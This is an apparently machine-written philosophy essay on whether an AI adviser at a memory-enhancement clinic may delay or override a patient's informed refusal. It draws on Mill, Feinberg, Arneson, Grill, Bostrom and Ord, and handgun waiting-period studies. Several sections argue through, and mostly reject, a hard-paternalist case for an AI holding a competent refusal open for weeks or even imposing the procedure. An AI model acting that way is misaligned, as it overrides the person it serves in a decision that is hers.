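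Feinberg also allows a statistical presumption against some acts that people hardly ever do voluntarily, such as blinding themselves. He rejects one for suicide because people's reasons for it vary so much. People's reasons for declining an enhancement will also vary, from religion to contentment. Evidence that many people later regret declining would not justify a presumption either. As Arneson explains the position, young people can start smoking voluntarily even if they know that older people tend to regret it. However, if the clinic's records showed that half of those who declined had misunderstood how long the effect lasts, that would be evidence about voluntariness and would justify asking everyone about the duration.

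It is harder to say how much a routine check may impose. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann, writing about general bans, require concrete grounds for believing that a person lacks judgment or is under pressure, and say that a serious risk or an apparently irrational act is not enough. Feinberg would allow more checking, since he wants others to confirm that a choice is voluntary whenever the danger is great. Asking everyone who declines a single question is easy to justify even without great danger, because it takes seconds and does not single out people whose refusals look odd. An AI that asks millions of people will still misread some of the answers. A routine two-week delay holds up everyone to find a few people, most of whom a question would have found, and nobody should assume without evidence that the extra days make a choice more voluntary.

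The AI may ask whether the woman knows that the effect is permanent, and whether anyone is pressing her to decline. As on the strict view, it may invite her reasons but should not require them. Feinberg imagines a man about to chop off his own hand, and a tribunal that must find out whether the choice is really his. Feinberg calls it a "dubious compliment" to the man's autonomy to make him prove that he is calm and competent. He adds that even a bad reason can help persuade the tribunal, as long as it makes the choice intelligible. If this man does not need a good reason, a woman who wants to keep her ordinary memory certainly does not.

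The check ends when the AI learns whether the refusal is voluntary. In one of Feinberg's examples, a drunk and badly informed man agrees to a dangerous proposal, and others may block the deal overnight. If he agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, soft paternalism no longer gives them a reason to stop him. Malm (2005) quotes Feinberg's remark that "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept" and takes it to imply that it doesn't matter how great the harm is or how slight the coercion. Once the woman has confirmed her refusal, the AI cannot hold it for another day just because the delay is short.

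Feinberg makes an exception that could keep a check open indefinitely. If a walker reads the sign at the bridge, hears the officer's warning and dismisses it as a lie, perhaps a capitalist plot, Feinberg would go on holding him, because the man still has not chosen to fall. Suppose the woman declines because she thinks the procedure would let the clinic read her thoughts, and she does not believe the AI's denial. By the same reasoning, her refusal is still not voluntary, and the AI might hold it open for years. But Feinberg restrains the walker because others know, or very nearly know, that the bridge is dangerous. Where there is only expert opinion, he would let a maverick scientist try out his home-made wings, although most of his colleagues doubt that they work. The woman does not risk injury by going home, and the denial she distrusts comes from the clinic offering the procedure. The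 AI should correct her clearly and then record her refusal, even if she is still mistaken.

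## The view that a large enough benefit justifies delay

Suppose the AI has asked its questions, and the woman, who is sober, well informed and under no pressure, still says no. A strict reader of Mill and a soft paternalist would both honor her refusal at once. A hard paternalist might object that the AI should wait a week before accepting her answer, in case she changes her mind, because the wait would be a small burden and the procedure could give her forty years of better memory. The philosophers who defend this kind of weighing wrote mostly about deaths, injuries and ruined health, so applying it to a declined enhancement is an extrapolation.

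### A week against forty years

The argument has five premises.

1. If something would be good for a person, others have a reason to help bring it about, even if she has voluntarily declined it.
2. Her right to decide for herself gives them a reason not to interfere, and this reason is weaker when the interference is slighter.
3. Holding her refusal for a week interferes with her only slightly.
4. The enhancement would benefit her greatly, and there is a real chance that she would accept it by the end of the week.
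5. When the reason for interfering is much stronger than the reason against it, others may interfere.

It follows that the AI may wait a week before acting on her refusal. Suppose one woman in a hundred would change her mind in that time. On average, each woman who waits then gains a hundredth of forty years, or almost five months, of better memory. These figures are invented, and waiting may change nobody's mind, but they show why the argument is attractive, since even a small chance of such a large benefit seems to outweigh a week's delay.

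Arneson defends the second and fifth premises. Every right protects some interest, he argues, and an infringement may damage that interest badly or hardly at all. His property right covers his spare shirt button, but losing the button would barely matter to him. Similarly, a seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice in a person's life both infringe the right against paternalism, but the theocracy does far more damage. Arneson calls an absolute ban on paternalism "fanaticism" because the good at stake can be enormous and the interference very slight.

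Feinberg, who held that sovereignty is all or nothing, would refuse to weigh the size of the benefit against the size of the intrusion. Arneson is more convincing here, because most people would tear a button off a man's shirt, over his protests, if that saved his life. But the example shows only that some benefits can outweigh the right, and a better memory may not be one of them.

Like Arneson, Shafer-Landau (2005) is a liberal who doubts Feinberg's case. In *Liberalism and Paternalism*, he calls it the most thorough critique of legal paternalism by any liberal philosopher, and says that he once found it convincing but is now less sure. He finds this uncomfortable, since he has strong liberal instincts and would like to be able to justify them.

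The first premise is harder to defend, because it counts a benefit that the woman has knowingly declined. Arneson's best support for it is the case of Tom, a young man who wants to kill himself because he has lost a job, a girlfriend, or a rabbit he had hoped to adopt. Tom isn't ill or deceived, and he knows he would get over it. Arneson thinks a theory that requires others to let him die is badly flawed. If Arneson is right, a person's good can count against even her voluntary choices.

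However, Tom is about to lose everything, while the woman is about to go home in good health. Arneson bases his explanation of Tom's case on a duty to make something worthwhile of one's life. He thinks coercion might be justified when a person fails egregiously in this duty, but would be wrong when she comes reasonably close to meeting it. A woman with an ordinary memory is nowhere near failing. Edmundson objects that Arneson's proposal relies on an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, which measures them by an ideal of how to live rather than by what the person wants. He considers this a drawback, though he allows that it may be worth accepting.

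Arneson also argues from fairness. Some people choose badly through no fault of their own, and on average they end up worse off. A ban on paternalism suits people who choose well, who would gain little from interference anyway, so he calls the ban "an ideology of the good choosers". At the clinic, a week's wait would do little harm to a careful woman and might help one who turns down everything new out of habit. But the AI would need a way to recognise bad choosers. If it treats refusing the procedure as a sign of bad choosing, it assumes that accepting is the right choice.

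### Sudden jumps

Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, argues that for Feinberg, once a person's choice is voluntary enough, her good no longer counts as a reason for interfering at all, rather than merely being outweighed by her liberty. Grill calls this "invalidation" and tests it on a new version of Mill's bridge. The walker is calm, intelligent and well informed about the bridge, and she wants to live, but she has miscalculated. Others have studied the bridge more thoroughly and firmly believe it is unsafe. Grill thinks they should stop her, though by the usual measures her choice is very voluntary.

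Feinberg could reply that a person's mistake makes her choice less voluntary. Grill answers that ignorance is only one of many factors in voluntariness and comes in degrees. A very small error can lead a very capable person to her death.

The degrees also create a problem at the threshold. Two people attempting suicide might differ only in that one has a tiny piece of information the other lacks, which puts her choice just above the line. Saving the life of the person below the line counts in full, and stopping her is overwhelmingly justified, while saving the other's life counts for nothing, and stopping her is overwhelmingly unjustified. Grill finds it unacceptable for such a small difference to change the verdict this much. A soft paternalist who counts a lost benefit as a harm would face the same problem at the clinic. If one woman slept an hour less than another and fell just below the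 line, forty years of better memory would count in favour of holding her refusal, but not in favour of holding the other woman's.

Grill suggests that opponents of paternalism could repair their view by giving a person's good less weight as her choice becomes more voluntary. A very large benefit might then justify a short delay even when the refusal is clear. Grill himself would drop the ban on paternalism altogether, though he adds that very often we should let people make their own mistakes.

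Grill does not dispute the practical reasons for a fixed threshold, such as those for a minimum voting age, because he objects to the ban as a moral principle.

Grill's argument is harder to apply at the clinic, because he accepts people's own views of what is good for them. The walker wants to live, so stopping her serves an aim she already has. If the woman says that a better memory would not improve her life, the AI has no benefit to weigh on Grill's assumption. His argument does apply if she is mistaken about a fact, or if she agrees that the procedure would be good for her but declines for another reason, such as her sister being unable to afford it. To justify delaying action on the refusal of a woman who likes her memory as it is, a paternalist needs the stronger claim that she is wrong about what is good for her.

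### Her own values or somebody else's

Conly makes a weaker claim in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people's decisions often fail to serve their own goals, so a government could sometimes advance those goals better by stopping people from acting on their decisions. A review in *Contemporary Political Theory* (2014) describes this as "means-only" paternalism, because individuals would still choose their own goals. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* quotes Conly as saying that interference must reflect people's actual values, "not the values we might like them to have".

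Conly's reasoning might support a delay if the woman badly wants to become an interpreter, keeps failing her vocabulary exams, and declines the enhancement only because she dislikes forms. But it doesn't support one if she has thought about her memory and wants to keep it as it is.

Ben-Moshe asks whether others may also correct a person's values, provided that the standard comes from that person. Mr. R. is paralysed from the neck down after a fall from a horse. A few days after the accident, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He has full capacity to decide, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse, because the trauma has cut Mr. R. off from his long-held values. Ben-Moshe calls this "internal" paternalism. Giving a Jehovah's Witness blood he had refused, on the grounds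 that most of society thinks his religion is mistaken, would be "external" paternalism.

Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating from her current values. Interference is easiest to justify if she could and the standard is also her own.

Suppose the woman watched her father lose his memory and has said for years that she would do anything to keep hers sharp. The day after his funeral, she declines the enhancement and says she never wants to hear the word "memory" again. Waiting a week before accepting her refusal would be internal paternalism if the reason were her own long-stated wish, but external paternalism, and much harder to defend, if the reason were that most people would like a better memory.

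The internal version also limits how long delay is justified. If Mr. R. talks things through over an extended period and still prefers to die, Ben-Moshe thinks his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. The same would apply to the woman if she still refused after her grief had eased. Ben-Moshe warns that paternalists may project their own values onto the other person, and that the person's deepest values may have changed. Disconnecting the ventilator would end Mr. R.'s chance to reconsider, but the woman could still change her mind after refusing, so the AI could record her refusal on the day after the funeral and see her again in the spring.

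### Being glad afterwards

Some defenders of paternalism appeal to "evaluative shift", a large change in what a person values. For example, a young man who thinks that only youth matters might save nothing and neglect his health, then at seventy reject both his old decisions and the values behind them. At twenty-five he knew his own values better than anyone else did, but he had no special knowledge of the values he would hold at seventy. People who had watched many others grow old might have predicted them better. He lives with the consequences at seventy, so respecting only the view he held at twenty-five does not obviously respect him.

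This argument doesn't require anyone to call the young man's values mistaken. It is still hard paternalism because, as Arneson points out, a person's later approval of an interference doesn't make their earlier choice less voluntary.

For enhancement, it matters what causes a person's values to change. The young man's values change with age, whether or not anyone makes him save. The woman might be glad at seventy that she had the procedure, but if she never has it, she might be equally glad that she left her memory alone. She would then approve of whichever life she had, so her approval could not show which was better. In the extreme case, a procedure that made people grateful for whatever was done to them would always seem justified afterwards. Ben-Moshe thinks that interference is harder to justify when people accept a standard only after a "nonrational conversion", such as a blow on the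 head. An operation on the brain could be uncomfortably similar to such a conversion.

But gladness can be good evidence even when it depends on the intervention. People who have learned to read are glad of it partly because of what reading has given them. A reasonable test is whether the woman could understand today, by thinking about it, the reasons she would later give. She can already appreciate, for example, why she would be glad to remember her daughter's first words. If instead she would be glad because the procedure had left her contemptuous of anyone who forgets a name, it would have changed her values, and her approval would be much weaker evidence. A memory procedure could probably pass this test, but one that altered mood or ambition would have more trouble.

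The best evidence would come from women who declined the procedure and never had it. If most of them wished at seventy that they had accepted, the procedure could not have caused their regret. The AI should tell the woman about such a finding. Even then, she can accept the offer as soon as her values change, having lost only the years in between, whereas the young man cannot go back and save the money.

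### Disrespect, and where the weighing stops

A common objection to delay is that it expresses disrespect. Ben-Moshe cites Seana Shiffrin's idea that a paternalist puts his own judgment or agency in place of the other person's. The insult need not depend on how long the interference lasts. A father who rings the bank to check each of his adult daughter's withdrawals may insult her even if he takes up only a minute of her time.

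A defender of delay could reply that the AI doesn't have to think the woman is a poor judge, since it could wait a week before acting on anyone's answer, whether yes or no. That would remove much of the insult, but the welfare argument gives a reason to delay only the refusals. If the AI delays only those, the woman can fairly conclude that it discounts her answer because she said no.

The defender might instead count the insult as one of the harms of delay. Many women would hardly mind it, but someone whose doctors have dismissed her for years might mind very much, so the third premise is not true of everyone. The AI could make an exception for anyone who objects. But if the woman can end the delay by objecting, the delay hardly overrides her and amounts to an offer of time to think.

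Critics can also ask how long a delay this argument would allow. If forty years of benefit outweigh a week's delay, they seem to outweigh a month's. The AI can also repeat the argument when the week ends, since another week would again interfere only slightly and nearly all of the benefit would still be available. Fifty-two such delays would leave her refusal unsettled for a year, though each was a slight interference.

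The defender can answer that further delay becomes less likely to help and more likely to harm. A woman who has confirmed her refusal three times is less likely to change her mind in the fourth week and more likely to be angry. Forcing the procedure on her would harm her far more than any delay, because it would violate her body and take away her say over her own mind. Arneson himself counts autonomy as a key part of a good life, and thinks a life in which others give the orders will not be a good one.

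This answer works for most enhancements, but it cannot rule out force in every case. Suppose the procedure would give her two hundred more years of healthy life. Arneson holds that a bad enough outcome can override any right, so he would have to consider operating on her against her will. The defender could add a rule that benefits may justify delay but never force. That rule is sensible, but like any firm guarantee against force, it makes a person's good suddenly stop counting at some point, which is what Grill objected to in Feinberg. The line between delay and force may also be hard to draw. Grill's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012) notes that there is no clear distinction between burdening a choice and preventing it.

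### When the adviser knows better

Mill argued for leaving people alone partly because each person knows her own interests best and cares most about them. According to Grill's article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Mill too optimistic. Hart argued that people pay too little attention to consequences, act on passing desires, suffer from inner compulsions and fall for subtle manipulation.

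Suppose the woman's adviser does know better. It has followed thousands of similar patients, and for ten years it has predicted her regrets more accurately than she has. Mill's point about knowledge then fails in her case, and so does his warning that outsiders rely on general presumptions, since the adviser knows her individually. This seriously weakens Mill's case. Arneson notes that Feinberg read Mill as opposing paternalism only as a strategy for maximising utility, and a strategy based on other people's ignorance is much harder to justify when they are not ignorant.

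Mill's point about caring still holds, because an adviser can know exactly what would be good for a patient and still work for a clinic that profits when patients accept. Two other arguments that Grill's article attributes to Mill also hold. People develop their characters by making their own choices, and varied "experiments in living" show others what is possible. If the adviser steered every patient towards the life it predicted she would like best, few people would be left to show what an ordinary memory is like at ninety.

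Mill also argues, in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode". This argument doesn't require him to be a good judge. It is too strong as an absolute claim, since Tom's suicide would be his own mode too, but it is plausible if it means that choosing one's own life is a large part of living well. On that reading, it is a strong objection to giving the woman a memory she doesn't want, but a much weaker objection to a week's delay, because she would still make the decision herself at the end.

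The adviser's knowledge is a better reason to inform her than to make her wait. If it knows facts that she doesn't, a pause gives it enough time to explain the important ones. If it knows something that words can't convey, such as what it is like to remember nearly everything, she won't learn that from a week at home either. If she wants time to think over what she has heard, she can ask for the week herself.

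## What is lost while a refusal stands

A defender of delay treats the better memory that the woman turns down as a loss, one large enough to make a week's wait seem minor. The walker on the unsafe bridge could also lose something, possibly his life, but that is something he already has, whereas the woman has never had the better memory. Whether that difference matters depends first on what counts as a harm.

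### Whether a missed benefit is a harm

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, compares three accounts. On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if she is worse off than she was before. On the counterfactual account, she suffers harm if an event leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. On the non-comparative account, she suffers harm if she is badly off, regardless of any comparison. If the walker falls and breaks his back, he suffers harm on all three accounts, because he was well a minute ago, he would still be well if he had turned round, and a broken back is bad in itself.

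The woman who goes home with an ordinary memory is as well off as she was yesterday, and she is not badly off. Her refusal can count as a harm only on the counterfactual account, and only if the procedure would have improved her life.

The best-known objection to the counterfactual account concerns missed benefits. *Harm* recounts Ben Bradley's example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman has harmed him, which Bradley finds implausible. Defenders have tried to repair the account. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) separates whether a harm exists from who is responsible for it. The woman might then be harmed by missing the procedure, though the AI that honored her answer would not be to blame. *Harming as making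 worse off* counts only events that make a person have a certain level of well-being, not those that merely allow it. Her refusal merely allows her memory to stay as it was, so on this version it probably isn't a harm.

Unruh gives up the counterfactual account and combines the other two. On her view, a person suffers a harm if she is badly off or if her well-being is lower than it was before. For example, a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points is still brilliant, but she has suffered a harm because she has lost something. A woman who declines to gain the same few points has not suffered a harm. Unruh adds that losses generally support a claim to compensation and missed benefits do not. This fits how people would treat the clinic, which would owe the woman money if it damaged her memory but not if it had never opened.

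Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, disputes Norcross's more sceptical view that an act is only ever better or worse than some particular alternative. Declining leaves the woman worse off than accepting would, but no worse off than if nobody had made her an offer. On Norcross's view, neither comparison determines whether she has really suffered a harm. If he is right, a paternalist who claims that her refusal harms her must also explain why accepting is the alternative that matters.

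A missed benefit can still be very large, and forty years of better memory may be worth more than avoiding a sprained ankle. So a hard paternalist can weigh the benefit itself without calling its loss a harm. But then he can't rely on the comparison with falling into the river, or simply assume that everybody would want to be stopped.

The comparison is closer for some other enhancements. If the woman declines a treatment that slows ageing, she will gradually lose strength and health that she has now, and on Unruh's account those losses are harms. Unruh discusses a dying patient whose doctor can give her a drug that slows her decline but cannot stop it. The patient is harmed either way, but less if she takes the drug. Refusing slower ageing therefore exposes the woman to a real loss, as walking onto the bridge does, although this loss takes decades and leaves plenty of time to warn her.

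### The reversal test

Measuring harm against a person's present state gives that state special status. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They describe an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar for filling out a questionnaire, then let them swap. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, but around 90 percent kept what they had.

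Another study asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with very reliable power and one with cheaper, less reliable power, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the first group, 60.2 percent preferred their existing service and 5.7 percent preferred the second group's. In the second group, 58.3 percent preferred their existing service and only 5.8 percent preferred the first group's.

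The reversal test is meant to detect this bias. When someone thinks that a change in one direction would be bad, Bostrom and Ord ask whether a change in the opposite direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which any small change makes things worse. Most points on a scale are not like that, so she needs to explain why this one is. At the clinic, the AI could ask the woman whether she would like a slightly worse memory. She would presumably say no, and then she would have to explain why her present memory is exactly right.

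Bostrom and Ord consider several possible explanations. Evolution may have settled on the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The burden of changing may outweigh the benefit, which could be why the United States has not gone metric. The change may also be too risky, or so great that it would produce a different person. They argue that none of these is a good reason to oppose raising human intelligence in general. But they assume a medically safe method, which a patient deciding about an actual operation cannot do. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes.

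Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with the costs and risks of changing. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, but a safe therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Nobody would add more poison to the water to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy when there was no poison, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that taking it then would have been good too.

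This argument is strong against a woman who says that a better memory would make her life worse, but much weaker against one who says that she doesn't want anyone to operate on her brain. The second woman would refuse an operation that worsened her memory for the same reason, and she isn't claiming that her memory is perfect. She might accept surgery to prevent memory loss but think it too much to undergo for an improvement.

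Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defends some preferences for the status quo. He relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have a reason to preserve existing valuable things even if they could replace them with something as good or better. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job still has reason to regret the exchange, however good the new children are. Nebel argues that people who oppose raising human intelligence can similarly have a reason to keep existing ways of life, so some such preferences pass the reversal test. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for the change may be stronger.

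In the woman's case, the strength of Nebel's reply depends on what the procedure would destroy. If it only helped her retain new vocabulary, it would add to her mind and replace very little. If it also kept every old humiliation vivid, she would lose her ability to forget, which she might reasonably want to keep. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also thinks Bostrom and Ord overlook a way to meet their challenge and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

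Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown attached to their mugs, and that this need not be irrational. They set the attachment aside because they are judging the consequences of enhancement, and fondness for the present state does not settle that question. But the woman is deciding about her own life, and her fondness for her own mind is an ordinary reason to refuse.

The AI can therefore use the test to ask her a good question during a pause, if she is willing to hear it. If she has no answer, she may still refuse to have her memory enhanced, and the test does not entitle the AI to discount that refusal. Bostrom and Ord ask only whether enhancement would have good consequences, and leave open whether there are limits on what people may do to bring them about.

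### An offer that stays open

Even if the refusal is a mistake, a delay is worth imposing only if it saves something the woman would otherwise lose. When the offer never expires, a delay saves nothing. Suppose she would change her mind on the ninth day. She can ask for the procedure that day whether the AI is waiting two weeks before accepting her refusal or accepted it at once and left the offer open. She goes without the better memory for nine days either way, but by accepting her refusal at once, the AI treats it as her decision.

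The AI can tell her that she may come back whenever she likes. It could also keep her test results on file, so that accepting later would take one phone call. Both measures make it easier for her to change her mind, whether nine or ninety days have passed. A defender of delay might say that she is more likely to reconsider if she knows the matter is still unsettled, but telling her she may come back provides most of that advantage.

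### A benefit that shrinks every day

Slower ageing seems to give the AI a better reason to hold a refusal, because time matters here. If a treatment halves the speed at which a person ages, a woman who declines it today and accepts it in a fortnight will have aged fourteen days instead of seven, and the treatment cannot reverse the extra seven. If she waits ten years, she will have aged five years more than she would have with the treatment.

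But she also loses the seven days during the delay. Calling her refusal provisional does not start the treatment, so her body ages at the usual rate while the AI waits. To save the seven days, the AI would have to treat her against her will and ask again afterwards. Mill's officer saves the walker by seizing him. He would not save him by only declaring that the decision was not yet final while the man kept walking.

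The urgency of the loss therefore supports either overriding her or informing her quickly, but not the course in between. Overriding her would mean giving a healthy woman a drug she has refused, which even most defenders of a short delay would think goes too far. Informing her quickly has almost no drawbacks. The AI should tell her in the first conversation what she would lose by waiting a year, since she cannot take this into account if she learns it later.

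### An enhancement already under way

Sometimes a person refuses by asking others to stop. A delay before treatment begins leaves her body alone, but if treatment continues during the delay, her refusal is overridden. Suppose the memory procedure consists of six weekly infusions, and after the third the woman says she doesn't want any more. If the AI waits a fortnight before acting on her refusal and keeps to the schedule, she will receive two infusions that she has refused, with only one left in the course.

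So the infusions have to stop as soon as she says so. The AI may still pause to tell her that the first three will have been wasted, as long as the pump is off while it does. If she then wants to continue, the nurse can restart the pump. Mill lets an officer turn a man back from an unsafe bridge, but nothing in the passage would let the officer force him across, so the size of the benefit does not justify carrying on, even if an interruption ruins the whole course.

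Stopping a procedure at once may still require some steps to end it safely. A surgeon whose patient withdraws consent under local anaesthetic has to close the wound, and a doctor may need to reduce some drugs gradually. These steps do not advance the enhancement. A refusal also does not oblige the clinic to undo what it has already done. Reversing the first three infusions would be another intervention in her brain, and she would have to agree to it separately.

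The same rule covers an enhancement that people receive by default, as they would if a hospital gave the infusions to every patient over fifty who didn't object. The study of electricity customers suggests that such an objection deserves particular weight. Both groups of customers tended to prefer what they already had, so some people who decline at an ordinary clinic may do so because they are attached to the familiar. Where enhancement is the default, the same tendency leads people to accept it. A woman who objects there has gone against that tendency, so her refusal is better evidence of what she wants.

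### An offer that closes for good

A delay can save something when the refusal itself ends the offer. Imagine that the procedure uses cells that the clinic has grown from the woman's own tissue, that it cannot grow another batch, and that it destroys the cells of anyone who declines. If the AI holds her refusal for a fortnight, the cells survive for a fortnight, and she can still change her mind. If it honors her refusal today, she can't. (A fixed deadline would be different. If the procedure stopped working on her fortieth birthday and that was tomorrow, a fortnight's delay would run past it.)

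Whether the delay is worthwhile then depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that her refusal is mistaken, in the sense that she would reject it if she understood her own situation better. Let r be the chance that the delay reveals the mistake, V what she loses if it goes undiscovered, and c the cost of the delay to her. The delay pays only if

q × r × V > c.

For illustration only, let q be 0.05, r 0.5, V 1,000 and c 10, with V and c in the same units of well-being. The expected gain from the delay is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 25, which exceeds the loss of 10, so the delay is worthwhile. If a thousand women decline, fifty are mistaken and twenty-five of those find out in time. Those twenty-five gain 25,000 units in total, while the thousand women together lose 10,000 units by waiting, which doesn't benefit the other 975.

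The result is sensitive to q. With the other figures unchanged, the delay no longer does more good than harm once q falls to 0.02. The value of q should be the chance of a mistake that remains after the AI has paused to check what she understood. If that pause catches four out of five mistakes, q falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the expected gain falls to 5, and the delay does more harm than good. An AI that used the error rate from before the pause would greatly overestimate the benefit of the delay.

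The same calculation can help decide whether the AI could keep extending the delay. After the first fortnight, 25 of the remaining 975 women are still mistaken. If a second fortnight again reveals half of the mistakes, the expected gain is about 12.8, which is still more than 10. A third would gain about 6.5, so the AI should stop after two. In practice r would probably fall sooner, because people notice the most obvious mistakes first. If r were only 0.2 in the second fortnight, the gain would be about 5 and the AI should stop after one.

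The formula leaves out the chance that the delay persuades someone who was right to refuse. Suppose two in a hundred of the women who were right to refuse give in during the fortnight, and that each of them loses 1,000 units by accepting. That adds an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 19. The total expected loss is then 29, which exceeds the gain of 25. A defender of delay needs evidence that waiting corrects more errors than it causes, which the size of V does not provide.

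When V is very large, even a tiny chance of a mistake can justify delay. If the enhancement were worth a million units, a one in ten thousand chance would be enough, since 0.0001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 is 50. The AI could then delay acting on practically any refusal of a much longer life, however clear it was. Under Feinberg's variable standard, the check at least ends once the choice proves voluntary enough. The formula alone has no such stopping point, so anyone who relies on it would do well to add one.

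A strict Millian would reject the calculation even if every figure in it were correct. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill describes "a circle around every individual human being" that no government should overstep, and he would include in it everything that concerns only that person's life. He thinks hardly any usefulness short of absolute necessity justifies forbidding an act, unless people of ordinary good intentions can come to believe they ought not to wish to do it. A fortnight's delay doesn't forbid anything, but q, r and V all describe the woman's own good, and on the strict view her own good is not a reason to suspend her answer, however large the product.

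Mill would also dispute the values of q and c. In *On Liberty* he says that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. So an AI that bases q on other patients' regrets should lower it when this patient, fully informed, still refuses. Mill would also raise c, because he thought interference harms people's faculties.

Defenders of the strict view should admit that, with the original figures, twenty-five women in a thousand permanently lose something they would have wanted and could have kept with a fortnight's delay. Among refusals of enhancement, this is the strongest case for delay, but it depends on the offer really closing, a pause not being enough, and the delay wrongly persuading few people.

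### Mill on decisions that cannot be undone

In the *Principles*, Mill makes an exception to the rule that people are the best judges of their own interests. It applies to someone who tries to decide now, irrevocably, what will be good for him in the distant future. Mill argues that we trust a person's judgment because it rests on experience, especially present and personal experience. That reason does not hold when he decides before he has any experience and cannot reverse the decision even if he later learns from experience that it was a mistake.

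Mill was thinking mainly of contracts to do something forever, or for a long time, with no power to withdraw. He wanted the law to be very suspicious of them and to refuse to support some of them. If it did support one, it should take every possible precaution to ensure that the parties entered it with foresight and deliberation, and an impartial authority should be able to release them if they made a good enough case. He thought this applied above all to marriage.

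This passage is mainly a reason against accepting, because a woman who says yes agrees to a permanent change before she has experienced it. Mill's exception does not apply to her if she says no and the offer stays open. A defender of delay could still find the passage more useful than the bridge, since a waiting period is an obvious way to encourage deliberation.

The refusal that destroys her cells is harder to place. It is as irrevocable as an acceptance, and she may regret it at sixty when nothing can be done, so Mill's doubts have some force here. But she has lived with an ordinary memory for decades, so she has present and personal experience of what she is choosing to keep, though none of the alternative. A woman who accepts irrevocably is choosing something she has never experienced, which is closer to what worried Mill.

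Mill's other discussion of irrevocable choice, in *On Liberty*, concerns a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill supports the law's refusal to enforce such a contract. Others leave a man's voluntary acts alone out of regard for his liberty, but by selling himself he gives up all further use of it, which defeats the purpose of leaving him alone. His remaining a slave is also no evidence that slavery suits him, because he is no longer free to leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free". He says these reasons apply far more widely, though the necessities of life continually require people to accept some limits on their freedom.

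Declining an enhancement is nothing like selling oneself into slavery, because the woman leaves the clinic with as much control over her life as she had when she arrived. Accepting one doesn't usually resemble slavery either, since a better memory takes no decisions away from her. It might if the implant needed monthly maintenance that only this clinic could provide, on whatever terms it liked. An enhancement that made her more compliant would be worse still. In cases like these, Mill's argument gives the AI a reason to question her acceptance, and perhaps to refuse it.

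Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery does not apply to refusing a longer life. A woman who could live to a hundred and sixty and chooses to die at eighty-five gives up a great deal of future liberty, but she remains free every day she lives, and she can change her mind for as long as the treatment would still work. If giving up possible years were a kind of slavery, smoking and mountain climbing would be too, and Mill's principle would protect very little.

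A refusal could come closer to the slavery contract if the woman tried to bind herself by telling the AI never to give her the procedure, even if she later begs for it. Mill says that perhaps all engagements, except those about money, should allow some liberty to withdraw. An AI that followed him would honor her refusal for as long as she maintained it, but would not hold her to it once she changed her mind.

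Mill's remedy for an irrevocable commitment is usually to provide a way out of it. The clinic could often do the same by storing the cells instead of destroying them. The AI would honor the woman's refusal at once and ask whether she wanted the clinic to keep the cells in case she reconsidered. If she agreed, the offer would stay open without any delay. She might say no, since it is her tissue and she may not want a clinic to have it. Destroying the cells would make her refusal irrevocable, and the AI could reasonably make sure she knew this first.

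## What waiting periods do to decisions

Making the woman whose refusal destroys her cells wait two weeks would help her only if people who wait often discover a mistake and seldom drop a decision that was right for them. The rates in that calculation were only illustrative, and better ones might come from laws that already make people wait before they buy a gun, have an abortion, are sterilized or get help to die.

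People who have to wait sometimes change their minds. Others do what they had planned later, and some lose the chance to do it. Official statistics often record only whether the act took place, so someone who changed their mind looks the same as someone who couldn't get a second appointment. A fall in the number of acts therefore doesn't by itself show that waiting helped anyone decide.

### Buying a handgun

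The best evidence in favour of waiting comes from laws that delay gun purchases. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in US state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait, typically two to seven days, with the change elsewhere over the same years. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent.

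A state might adopt a waiting period just when its level of violence is changing for some other reason. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at 1990 to 1998, when the federal Brady Act forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait. They again estimated a 17 percent fall in gun homicides, along with a 6 percent fall in gun suicides. The Brady Act also required background checks, so the researchers had to separate the two effects statistically.

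Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, used a similar method and got nearly the opposite pattern. They found 2 to 5 percent fewer firearm suicides in states that delayed purchases, but no statistically significant change in homicides. In an earlier draft, they argue that a delay might not prevent many murders because most criminals report getting their guns through theft, family, friends or private sales. Luca and colleagues' suicide estimate is also less secure than their homicide estimate, because it did not hold up when they allowed each state its own long-term trend.

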